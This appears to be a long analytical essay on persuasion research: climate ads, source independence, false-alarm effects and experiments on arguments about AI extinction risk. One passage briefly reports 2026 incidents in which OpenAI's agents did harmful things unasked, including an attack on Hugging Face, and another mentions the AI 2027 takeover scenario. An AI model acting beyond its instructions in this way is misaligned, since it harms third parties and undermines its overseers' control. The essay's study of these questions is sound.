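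However, the advantage from repetition lasted only a few weeks. After eight weeks the two groups were level, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded.

The researchers also found no backlash and no difference between the parties, which fits poorly with So and Song's conclusion that repetition puts off people with unfavourable views. Party only roughly indicates those views, since some Republicans worry about the climate, so the study could have missed a backlash among a small hostile group. Still, the panel was about three times the size of So and Song's sample. A campaign that sends three messages to a mixed audience probably won't lose supporters overall.

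Persuading people to act is harder than changing what they believe. In an experiment reported in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics read one newspaper article, about either climate change or another subject. Reading about climate change raised their sense of its urgency by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation rose by only 0.07. If the index is a plain average, the other three outcomes rose by about 0.02 on average.

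*The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* similarly reports that telling people what climate scientists think changed their beliefs briefly but did not make them more likely to want policy action or to donate money. Skurka, Myrick and Yang did find that intentions to act rose over a week of headlines, but people can report an intention without acting on it.

### Climate advertising outside the laboratory

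People in experiments read what the researcher gives them, but an advert has to compete with everything else on a person's phone, some of which contradicts it. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested climate adverts under these conditions in the summer of 2019, in two competitive congressional districts in Missouri and Georgia. According to The Journalist's Resource, the team randomly chose zip codes to receive online videos for a month, and people there received an average of about seven. The speakers were people Republicans might trust, including a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman.

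The researchers then surveyed 800 people in the areas with adverts and 800 in the areas without them.

| Belief | Republicans without adverts | Republicans with adverts | Democrats without adverts | Democrats with adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | not given | not given |

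The sample contained 540 Republicans. If they were split evenly between the two sets of zip codes, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about eight points. The seven-point difference on whether warming is real is therefore weak evidence, but the 16-point difference on future generations is much too large to dismiss as chance.

In this study, an audience that was largely unfavourable at first moved towards the message after about seven exposures. The choice of speakers may explain why it did not react like So and Song's unfavourable participants. The adverts also targeted simple factual beliefs, which are closer to the short claims that Jiang and colleagues repeated than to support for a policy. An AI campaign aimed at sceptical conservatives might similarly do better with a general as its speaker than with a technology executive. But Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how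 long the change lasted, and they compared seven adverts with none, so the first two could have produced the whole change.

Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, showed silent Instagram videos of 10 to 15 seconds to people who don't follow the news. In two of three climate tests, people who had watched a video still answered differently from a comparison group 229 days later. For example, their odds of correctly saying that the climate is changing much faster than in prehistoric times were about 2.25 times the comparison group's.

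It would be surprising if a few seconds of silent video had an effect for seven months when the effect of three messages wore off in two. More likely, the groups differed from the start, and that difference would not fade. Anyone who had watched at least half of a video counted as treated, and those people were probably more interested in the climate than people who scrolled past. The researchers tried to assign people by month of birth, but Instagram's advertising system delivered the adverts unevenly by age and gender. Wertz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make strong causal claims. Their study also did not test the effect of repetition, because they stopped showing a video to anyone who had watched half of it.

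The longest campaign with published figures is Science Moms, which has advertised to suburban American women since 2021. AVDF, a foundation that helped fund it, reports that by the end of 2024 the campaign had raised support for immediate government action by 9.4 percentage points, from an implied baseline of about 44%. The importance the women gave the issue rose by 25% over four years. The cost of winning each strong supporter fell from $42 in 2021 to $19 in 2024.

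A funder has an incentive to present its grant as a success, so these figures should carry less weight than Goldberg's. If they are roughly right, though, the adverts had not worn out after four years. Each new supporter would normally cost more to win over than the last, because the easiest people to persuade come first. The campaign kept testing and changing its adverts, from children's lungs to "unnatural disasters", which may have made up for any wear-out.

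It also benefited from extreme weather. According to AVDF, audiences were twice as receptive to climate messages after such events, and an advertising push that followed Hurricanes Helene and Milton in October 2024 won supporters for less than $10 each.

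## Do many voices saying the same thing count as more evidence?

Science Moms and the other climate campaigns each repeated their own message, but warnings about AI and the replies to them come from many different people. Several people who agree can give a listener more reason to believe a claim than one person who repeats it. How much more depends on source independence, the degree to which they reached the claim separately rather than from a shared source.

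### One report or five

Suppose Ruth gives a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears it from someone who is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. That should double her odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If four more equally reliable people have reached the same conclusion independently, each doubles the odds again.

But suppose the other four repeat whatever the first person says. They would have made the claim whether it was true or false, so hearing them gives Ruth no new information, and she should stay at 18%.

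| What Ruth hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report, five times | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Five reports with three separate origins | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Five independent reports | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Most real cases fall in the middle, because people who pass on a claim sometimes check it first. Suppose each of the four always passes on a true claim but drops a false one a fifth of the time. Each then multiplies the odds by 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8), and Ruth should end at about 35%. People can also get a claim from the same source without copying each other. Five researchers who learned a mistaken argument from the same book will all be wrong, even if each thought it over alone.

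The arithmetic is the same for five people who call the danger imaginary.

### Do listeners notice a shared source?

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, told 177 students about a focus group of New Jersey homeowners who had discussed preserving open land. The students read comments from the group, then estimated how many homeowners in the whole state supported the idea. The average estimate was 57% among students who read one comment in favour, 66% among those who read three by the same man, and 72% among those who read the same three comments attributed to three people.

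Jim therefore gained 9 points by repeating himself, about 60% of the 15 points that three separate people gained. Weaver and colleagues write that one repeated voice was on average 90% as influential as three, but they seem to have compared the raw ratings without subtracting the effect of a single comment. In another experiment, an email program appeared to have printed one comment three times. Readers who saw the three copies estimated more support for the opinion than readers who saw the comment once, even if they noticed that the copies were identical.

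Knowing a group's views protected students from the effect of repetition, but not for long. When one Republican repeatedly called for a softer line on abortion, students who knew the party's position did not judge the softer line to be more popular. But when Princeton students read one person's repeated calls for professional schools, which went against campus opinion, the repetition raised their estimates of support after a delay of only five minutes.

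These experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed, and an opinion can seem popular without seeming right. Weaver and colleagues cite an older experiment in which hearing one student give three arguments for an exam persuaded people no more than hearing one argument.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) measured people's confidence in the claim itself. In their first experiment, 240 people read made-up news articles about the Japanese economy. A baseline group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. Two other groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. For one of these groups, the optimistic articles cited four different experts, and for the other they cited the same expert four times. The table shows how much more confident each of these two groups was than the baseline group, on a 100-point scale, in this experiment and three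 variations on it.

| Material | Different sources | One source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| The Japan articles, with a question about the sources first | +14 | +11 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first three experiments, people gave one repeated source almost as much weight as four separate ones, which Yousif and colleagues call the illusion of consensus. This happened even though most people could remember which sources they had seen. In a further experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable. When those participants read the articles, the gap between the repeated-source and different-source conditions was 6 points and not statistically significant, though the groups were too small to rule out that they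 gave the repeated source somewhat less weight.

The bear sighting is an exception to the illusion because four articles quoting one student are obviously about the same sighting. An economist quoted by four journalists might be unusually good, so giving the repeated expert some extra weight is not always a mistake. A forecast about AI is much more like a claim about the economy than a report of a bear, so listeners are probably prone to the illusion when they hear one.

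Later experiments found that people can notice whether claims come from different sources or from one repeated source. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues pointed out in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* that earlier studies had usually stopped at three or four voices. They showed 132 people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. After four favourable posts, confidence differed little between people who saw different experts cited and people who saw the same one. With further posts, confidence kept rising for different experts but levelled off for the repeated one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had the same result. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people gave independent voices more weight only when the experimenters strongly emphasised that the voices were independent.

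Many people overlook whether the sources behind a consensus are independent. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (Alister, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), 78 Americans judged 60 real claims from mock posts. Nearly everyone moved towards the consensus, but most responded much the same whether or not its sources were independent. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently preferred a consensus from independent sources.

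Repetition is easy to notice when ten posts in a row name the same professor. It is much harder for Ruth to notice, because podcast guests who say that AI could escape human control seldom explain where the idea came from.

### How the same voices can push two people apart

Listeners who disagree about which voices are independent can reach opposite conclusions without reasoning badly. Suppose Ruth and her brother both start at 50% on whether warnings about AI are right, then hear five people give the warnings and five dismiss them. Ruth thinks the five who warn reached their views separately and the five who dismiss are repeating one talking point. If each independent opinion doubles or halves the odds, the warnings multiply hers by 32 and the dismissals halve them, so she goes to 94%. Her brother makes the opposite assumption and goes to 6%.

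Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, found that the beliefs of 351 people did move apart under conditions like these. They also surveyed supporters of the main British and American parties, who saw their own side as much more independent than the other (d = 0.87 in Britain and 0.82 in the United States). If people worried about AI and people unworried about it also see their own side as more independent, adding equal numbers of voices to both sides could widen the gap between them.

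### Citing experts again and again

Most studies of appeals to authority have tested whether citing an expert helps, and researchers have only recently studied how often to do it. *When Experts Speak Too Often* (2026) examines how frequent appeals affect people's intentions to act on climate change. *The impact of frequent appeals to authority on public response* (2025), a Chinese study that combined text analysis with two experiments, looked at attitudes and emotions. People responded worse to climate messages with frequent appeals than to those with occasional ones, apparently because they felt someone was trying to persuade them. The microcredit interview had produced the same suspicion.

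Frequent appeals to authority did harm only when the mix of authorities was what the study calls "low-equilibrium", which presumably means that one type dominated. When the mix was more balanced, frequent appeals improved the response. So a message that quotes a computer scientist, a general and an insurer may remain effective through more repetition than one that quotes three computer scientists. It would also usually be better evidence, since people in different professions are less likely to have got their views from the same source.

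### Telling people how many experts agree

A campaign can also use consensus messaging, which states how many experts agree instead of presenting them individually, as in "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate". Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message did a lot to correct people's ideas of what scientists think (d = 0.47), but it barely changed their own beliefs about climate change (d between 0.06 and 0.10) and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference. The messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them, as one would expect if repetition has diminishing returns.

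When nearly all the scientists in a field agree, a listener can infer either that they are good at finding the truth or that they are biased in the same direction. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans how they would view climate change and climate scientists if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of the scientists agreed. In the group that received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average. But people also came to see the scientists as more skilled and more biased.

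Raising the stated level of expert agreement from 97% to 99% lowered belief for 54% of participants. This is weak evidence that near-unanimity makes people suspicious, because the increase is tiny and random variation in answers would lower belief for roughly half of participants anyway. A better reason to take this suspicion seriously is that one of the remedies worked. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of the consensus figure. Explaining how experts reached their view therefore seems to strengthen belief more than only stating how many agree.

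Doubt can spread in the same way. Dolan (2025) describes research in which brief exposure to climate misinformation made scientists seem less united, which in turn tended to lower belief and support for action.

Experimenters have also tested consensus messages about AI, but in favour of the technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased how much people thought scientists agreed. People who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn were linked to greater support for AI research. As in So and Song's climate study, the messages' effect on perceived agreement is more certain than the later steps from perceived agreement to support.

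A consensus message about AI danger may not work as well as the one about climate change. The argument from expert opinion did poorly when the research group AI Impacts polled the public, and AI experts have no consensus comparable to the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming.

### How independent are the voices on AI?

The people who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement all endorsed one sentence that somebody else had drafted. Each of them could have refused, and several had reputations to lose, so they resemble people who check a claim before passing it on rather than people who just repeat it. But many of them work in the same small field, read the same papers and know each other. If ten signatures were fully independent and each doubled the odds, Ruth should go from 10% to 99%, but she should move much less if the signers' judgements overlap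 heavily. I would be surprised if hundreds of signatures were stronger evidence than a handful of independent judgements.

Quoting also makes one source seem like several. If a newspaper, a podcast and a senator all quote Geoffrey Hinton, Ruth has heard one man's opinion three times.

The warnings of September 2026 are a harder case. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic drew 24 million views, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) soon listed nine AI experts with similar warnings, describing the others as prompted by Coxon's. The warnings were therefore not independently timed, but the experts may have formed their opinions independently, since a colleague's resignation can give people the courage to say what they already thought. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who said he now saw "meaningful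 risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. For Ruth's purposes, it matters whether new evidence or other people's alarm had changed Christiano's estimate.

The replies have similar problems. At least one of the people who argued in September that a slowdown would help China was openly following Donald Trump. A lobbying campaign that paid several people to make one argument would be a clearer case. On climate change, Yousif and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80% of the climate-denying blogs examined relied on one person, who had done no relevant research. Someone could measure the same kind of reliance for AI by tracing a few hundred articles, on both sides, back to their original sources.

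Other critics of the warnings look more independent. Trump, Natasha Lennard and Timnit Gebru have little in common politically and give conflicting reasons, so they are unlikely to have copied each other. However, talk of extinction could benefit AI companies even if the danger is real, so Ruth should not count all three critics as evidence that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

### What a survey adds to a letter

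A letter doesn't show how many people declined to sign it. In a field of 10,000 researchers, an organiser could find 300 signatures whether 3% or 60% of them agreed. A survey also counts unworried people, and it lets respondents answer in private, without seeing which famous names have already signed.

The results look quite different from the letters. Kestin and Soares compare their Harvard audience, whose median estimate of existential risk was 50% before the talk, with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Harvard question assumed that AI development would go ahead unimpeded. Five per cent is still alarming for an outcome like extinction, but a listener who had heard only the most worried experts would probably guess that the researchers' median was much higher.

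Surveys also show disagreement that a joint statement hides. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 areas most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of them, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%. Random picks would have given each area 12.5%. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, so they may have disagreed even more at the start.

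In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Most of those who agreed therefore cannot have been persuaded by that argument, at least not under its usual name. This makes their agreement somewhat more independent of the best-known writers on AI risk, but it also means they know less about what those writers say. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

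Survey respondents may not have formed their views independently, and worried researchers may be more likely to respond. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. By then, those researchers could have spent two months reading about Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. A survey could check for this influence by asking researchers when they formed their view and what persuaded them.

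## Does trust fall when repeated warnings are not followed by harm?

Ruth can also judge the speakers on her podcast by their record. After six months of warnings about AI, her job and her town are much as they were in June, and she may wonder whether the speakers know what they are talking about. The false alarm effect, also called the cry-wolf effect after Aesop's fable, is a loss of trust or response after warnings that were not followed by harm.

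The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described his laboratory experiments on the effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants received warnings that an electric shock was coming. In one set-up, three successive warnings gave them three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz examined how false alarms affected fear and protective behaviour, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restored credibility.

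Evidence from outside the laboratory is much less consistent. Laboratory participants know whether the shock they were warned about came, but people elsewhere often can't tell whether a warning was false.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a good test because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are not followed by a tornado. Forecasters call this share the **false alarm ratio**.

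*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The effect is large, but casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

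For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned residents of 17 places within a month of a tornado or tornado warning, and 804 people answered. The odds that someone took shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower for every additional ten percentage points in their county's false alarm ratio.

The researchers urged caution about this result because only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part and the associations were weak. Also, the ratio varied only between the 17 places, so the 804 interviews provide far less information about its effect than 804 independent observations would.

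A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of about 4,000 adults in the American Southeast. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. But the average ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, so the study mostly compared counties with high false alarm ratios to counties with even higher ones.

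Other evidence is just as mixed. In a dissertation on weather warnings, LeClerc cites research showing that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again. But after a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

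*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) studied more than 3,000 alerts using location data from 17 million mobile devices. People sought shelter quickly, but *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, another version of the study, reported that this response weakened over time. Alerts with no strike nearby could explain the decline, but so could exhaustion after months of war.

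### Why actual and perceived false alarms give different answers

People are bad at estimating how often warnings are false alarms. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the average guess was 39%, less than half the true figure, and people in counties with higher false alarm rates did not guess higher (r was about 0.01). Nearly 65% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%.

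People have to decide for themselves whether a tornado warning was a false alarm, because nobody announces it, and they define the term differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them said that forecasters lied. Only 2% thought there was no such thing as a false alarm. People who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms.

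The actual ratio is therefore measured for a whole county, while the perceived ratio depends mostly on the person reporting it. People can learn from neighbours not to shelter without counting failed warnings themselves, so the actual ratio could be linked to behaviour but not to perception. People who report many false alarms may simply follow warnings closely, which might explain an odd result in Lim and colleagues' study. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly *more* likely to have taken protective action, and so were people who thought the alerts more accurate. An earlier study that Lim and colleagues cite found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, so the evidence on perception conflicts as well.

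False alarms do not always annoy people. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study reported much more relief after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. These are people's predictions about themselves, though. A resident of Carnation, a town with a history of false siren alarms, told Nautilus that at the next siren she would probably panic but wait to find out whether it was real, which could be as deadly as ignoring it.

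There is no official count of failed AI warnings, so listeners have only their own impressions of how many have failed. If these impressions form as they do for tornado warnings, people who distrust AI companies will remember more false alarms than people who trust them, even if both groups have heard the same warnings.

### Stating a probability helps

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared issuing fewer warnings with stating how likely the event is, as ways of dealing with false alarms. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results of the experiment, in which 354 students each managed a road-salting company. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting therefore saves money on average when the chance of freezing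 is above 20%.

A computer advised most of the students when to salt. It recommended salt to some at a 10% chance of freezing, which produced many false alarms, and to others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the advised students also saw the probability. They all rated their trust from 1 to 6.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Advice that was a false alarm | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
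|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The experiment found a false alarm effect, as trust tended to rise when false alarms became rarer. But cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no reliable difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions, and cutting them further meant missing more than half of the freezing nights. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice worked better. It slightly raised trust across all the thresholds, and it improved both compliance and decisions when the advice used the 20% threshold.

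The range of false alarm rates was narrow, and the students were risking imaginary money. Still, the result makes sense, because a mild night looks like a forecasting mistake after "freezing tonight" but not after "a 30% chance of freezing." *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues that compliance with volcano alerts falls most when people take them as yes-or-no predictions, and suggests presenting them as signs of elevated risk, as fire-danger ratings do.

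### How far should trust fall?

Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose that 70% of a discerning source's warnings come true, compared with 20% of an undiscerning source's. Ruth starts out 80% confident that a source is discerning, or odds of 4 to 1. A discerning source's warning has a 30% chance of being a false alarm and an undiscerning source's has an 80% chance, so each false alarm multiplies her odds by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. After two false alarms, the odds are 0.56 to 1, or a probability of 36%.

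| Record so far | Chance the source is discerning | Chance its next warning comes true |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 80% | 60% |
| One false alarm | 60% | 50% |
| Two false alarms | 36% | 38% |
| Two false alarms, then a true one | 66% | 53% |

Ruth has lost most of her trust in the source, but its next warning still has a 38% chance of being right. In the road-salting game, that would be high enough to justify buying salt. People can reasonably lose most of their trust in a source and still act on its warnings, if the precaution is minor and the harm would be serious.

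A few years without harm are only weak evidence against a warning about a rare event. Suppose someone claims that AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, and Ruth thinks it equally likely that the claim is true or that there is no risk. If the claim is true, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If there is no risk, it is 100%. Three such years should lower her confidence in the claim only from 50% to about 46%.

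The fall is larger for bolder claims. Each row below starts from 50%.

| Claimed yearly risk | After 3 quiet years | After 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 47% |
| 5% | 46% | 37% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

It would take 27 years without harm for confidence in the 5% claim to fall to 20%. Its supporters might repeat it thousands of times during those years, but it would still be a single forecast. If Ruth counted each podcast as a separate failed tornado warning, her trust in the speaker would fall to 36% after only two weeks without harm.

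### The record of AI warnings

The best-known supposed false alarm in AI concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released progressively larger versions, ending with the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then many people remembered OpenAI as having called the model "too dangerous to release". No disaster followed, and GPT-2's successors were soon much more capable.

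How much this should count against OpenAI depends on what the company had claimed. It had called the staged release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. That warning was like a forecast of a 30% chance of frost followed by a mild night, whereas the popular version of it was simply wrong. Later models did make fake text and spam very cheap to produce, so OpenAI seems to have been right about the technology but early in warning of the danger.

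Forecasts with dates are easier to score. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still hiring radiologists. This is a reason to doubt Hinton's timing, especially about jobs, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

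*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is about to face a similar test. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, with human extinction a few years later in one of its two endings. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the breakthrough, but that a later date was more likely than not. If they had given 2027 a 25% chance and the year passed without the breakthrough, a reader who started with 50% confidence in their forecast should lower it to about 43%. A reader who remembers only the title will probably conclude that the forecast failed completely.

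People who see companies' warnings as marketing trust them less from the start. Suppose Ruth's brother thinks there is only a 30% chance that a company leader is discerning. After two false alarms, his estimate should fall to 6%, compared with 36% for Ruth. He may also count more events as false alarms if he is like the people who told Trainor and colleagues that forecasters lie.

Some warnings have partly come true. Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might do harmful things nobody had asked for, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its agents did so, including the July attack on Hugging Face. These incidents favour the people who predicted such behaviour over those who called it science fiction. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because badly tested software can also do damage without leading to a catastrophe. If incidents like these are twice as likely in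 a world where AI will escape human control as in one where it won't, someone who gave that outcome a 20% chance should raise it to 33%.

They may also change how people remember earlier warnings. Trainor and colleagues suspect that their interviewees reported few false alarms partly because a tornado had just struck. Listeners who had considered the GPT-2 warning a false alarm might similarly have become more forgiving after July.

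### Are the people warning about AI crying wolf?

People who warn about AI risk face a stronger objection than Donald Trump's, which was that the same people had warned about climate change. In 2019 the worry was GPT-2. In 2023 an open letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. By 2026 the warnings were about models that did not yet exist. If the warnings are always about the next model, no existing model can show that they are wrong, and listeners have good reason to discount a source whose claims can't be tested.

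The absence of harm so far does not refute a warning about a rare or later harm. Three years without harm barely count against a 5% yearly risk, and they count even less if the risk comes only from much stronger systems. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, years of cars crossing it safely do not prove the engineer wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same kind of conditional claim about superintelligent AI, so the years before anyone builds one do not test it.

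This reply is correct, but it would work equally well for an imaginary danger, such as a claimed 5% yearly risk of alien invasion. It shows only that the quiet years have not settled whether the warnings are right, so listeners have to rely on the arguments and on smaller events in the meantime. It also gives little help to anyone who has said that disaster is probable within a year or two.

Dismissals of a risk deserve the same scrutiny as warnings, because false reassurance can lead to more deaths and a greater loss of trust than a false alarm. According to the eruption paper, people later judged a 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no eruption followed, while failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and at two other volcanoes drew lasting criticism. A study cited in both tornado papers found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust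 in the National Weather Service.

### Making the warnings checkable

A checkable warning names an event, a date and a probability. The Center for AI Safety's statement has none of these, so events cannot prove it wrong. The warning "AI could get out of control" is almost as hard to check. To make it checkable, a forecaster could say, "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI agent acting without instructions will cause at least $100 million of damage." If the forecast depends on a condition, such as companies continuing to develop AI at their present speed, the forecaster should say so in advance.

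One common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a sceptic gives the same event a 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, the 30% forecast gets 0.09 and the sceptic's gets 0.0001. If it does, they get 0.49 and 0.98. One question is little evidence of who has the better judgement, but after 50 it would be fairly clear. Since nobody can build up a track record of predicting extinction, the questions would have to be about smaller harms.

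Allan Mazur looked back at alarms about technology 30 to 50 years after they were raised and found that some features visible from the start helped separate true warnings from false ones. He considered who first raised each alarm, the biases of its main sponsors and how the media covered it. But these features can't show for certain whether a new warning is true.

Admitting mistakes may help too. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism and increase trust. An AI company could, for example, publish a yearly comparison of its past warnings with what happened.

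### When the warning prevents the harm

Sheltering does not stop a tornado, so a tornado warning's accuracy doesn't depend on whether people obey it. But acting on a warning about disease or AI can prevent the harm it predicts. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning*, a review of disease warning systems, notes that when prevention works, the lack of an outbreak can make people doubt the warning and ignore the next one.

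This can badly distort a source's record. Suppose a discerning source issues ten warnings, seven about real dangers. People act on the warnings and prevent five of the seven harms. Only two harms occur, so the source appears to have been right 20% of the time, the same as the undiscerning source in the earlier example. A listener who updates on that record will stop trusting the source because people acted on its warnings.

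When a predicted harm doesn't occur, whoever warned of it can claim that the warning prevented it. The best check is to look at people who ignored the warning. If half of all AI companies adopt a safeguard and the other half have many more incidents, the warning was probably sound. If neither group has any incidents, the danger was probably smaller than it seemed. A serious near miss that the safeguard stopped would also be evidence for the warning.

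GPT-2 is easier to judge than most cases because OpenAI later released the full model it had withheld. Anyone could download it from November 2019, so withholding it cannot explain why little harm was apparent in the months that followed. The nine-month delay may still have given other people some time to prepare.

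## What do experiments show about arguments for AI risk?

In experiments by academics, bloggers and campaign groups, a single session of arguments about AI risk usually raised average worry slightly, though in two of the studies more than six in ten people did not change their estimate. Only one study seems to have measured how long the change lasts, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that repeats the arguments over days or weeks.

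### What one article can do

The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports one of the earliest tests. The Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, recruited 500 American and Dutch people and had each read one article or watch one video about the dangers of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

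The Existential Risk Observatory ran a similar study in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven news items. The largest rise, 11 percentage points, followed a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to stop. The smallest, about 4 points, followed another *Time* article and a Fox News article. Items from outlets participants trusted more tended to have larger effects, but only 50 people saw each item. A Fox News video also had about the same effect as an item from the more trusted *Economist*.

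Neither study had a comparison group. Participants answered the same question twice, with a warning in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see, and some of the rise may be due to politeness.

Asking people whether an argument changed their minds is even less reliable. In an informal pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. Studies that compare people's answers before and after they encounter an argument find that far fewer change their answers.

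### The argument about music

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts informally polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. Ten were real arguments for AI risk, and the other was a sham that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

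In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 20% and 15% about six times in 100. Participants who answered with a slider also moved more in both directions than those who typed a number, probably because it is hard to return a slider to the same place, so some of the apparent changes of mind were noise.

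A high rating for an argument is poor evidence that it makes people more worried about AI. Participants rated the sham argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from last at raising estimates. They may have rated it highly simply because they agreed that AI will affect music. One person who read a real argument gave it 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

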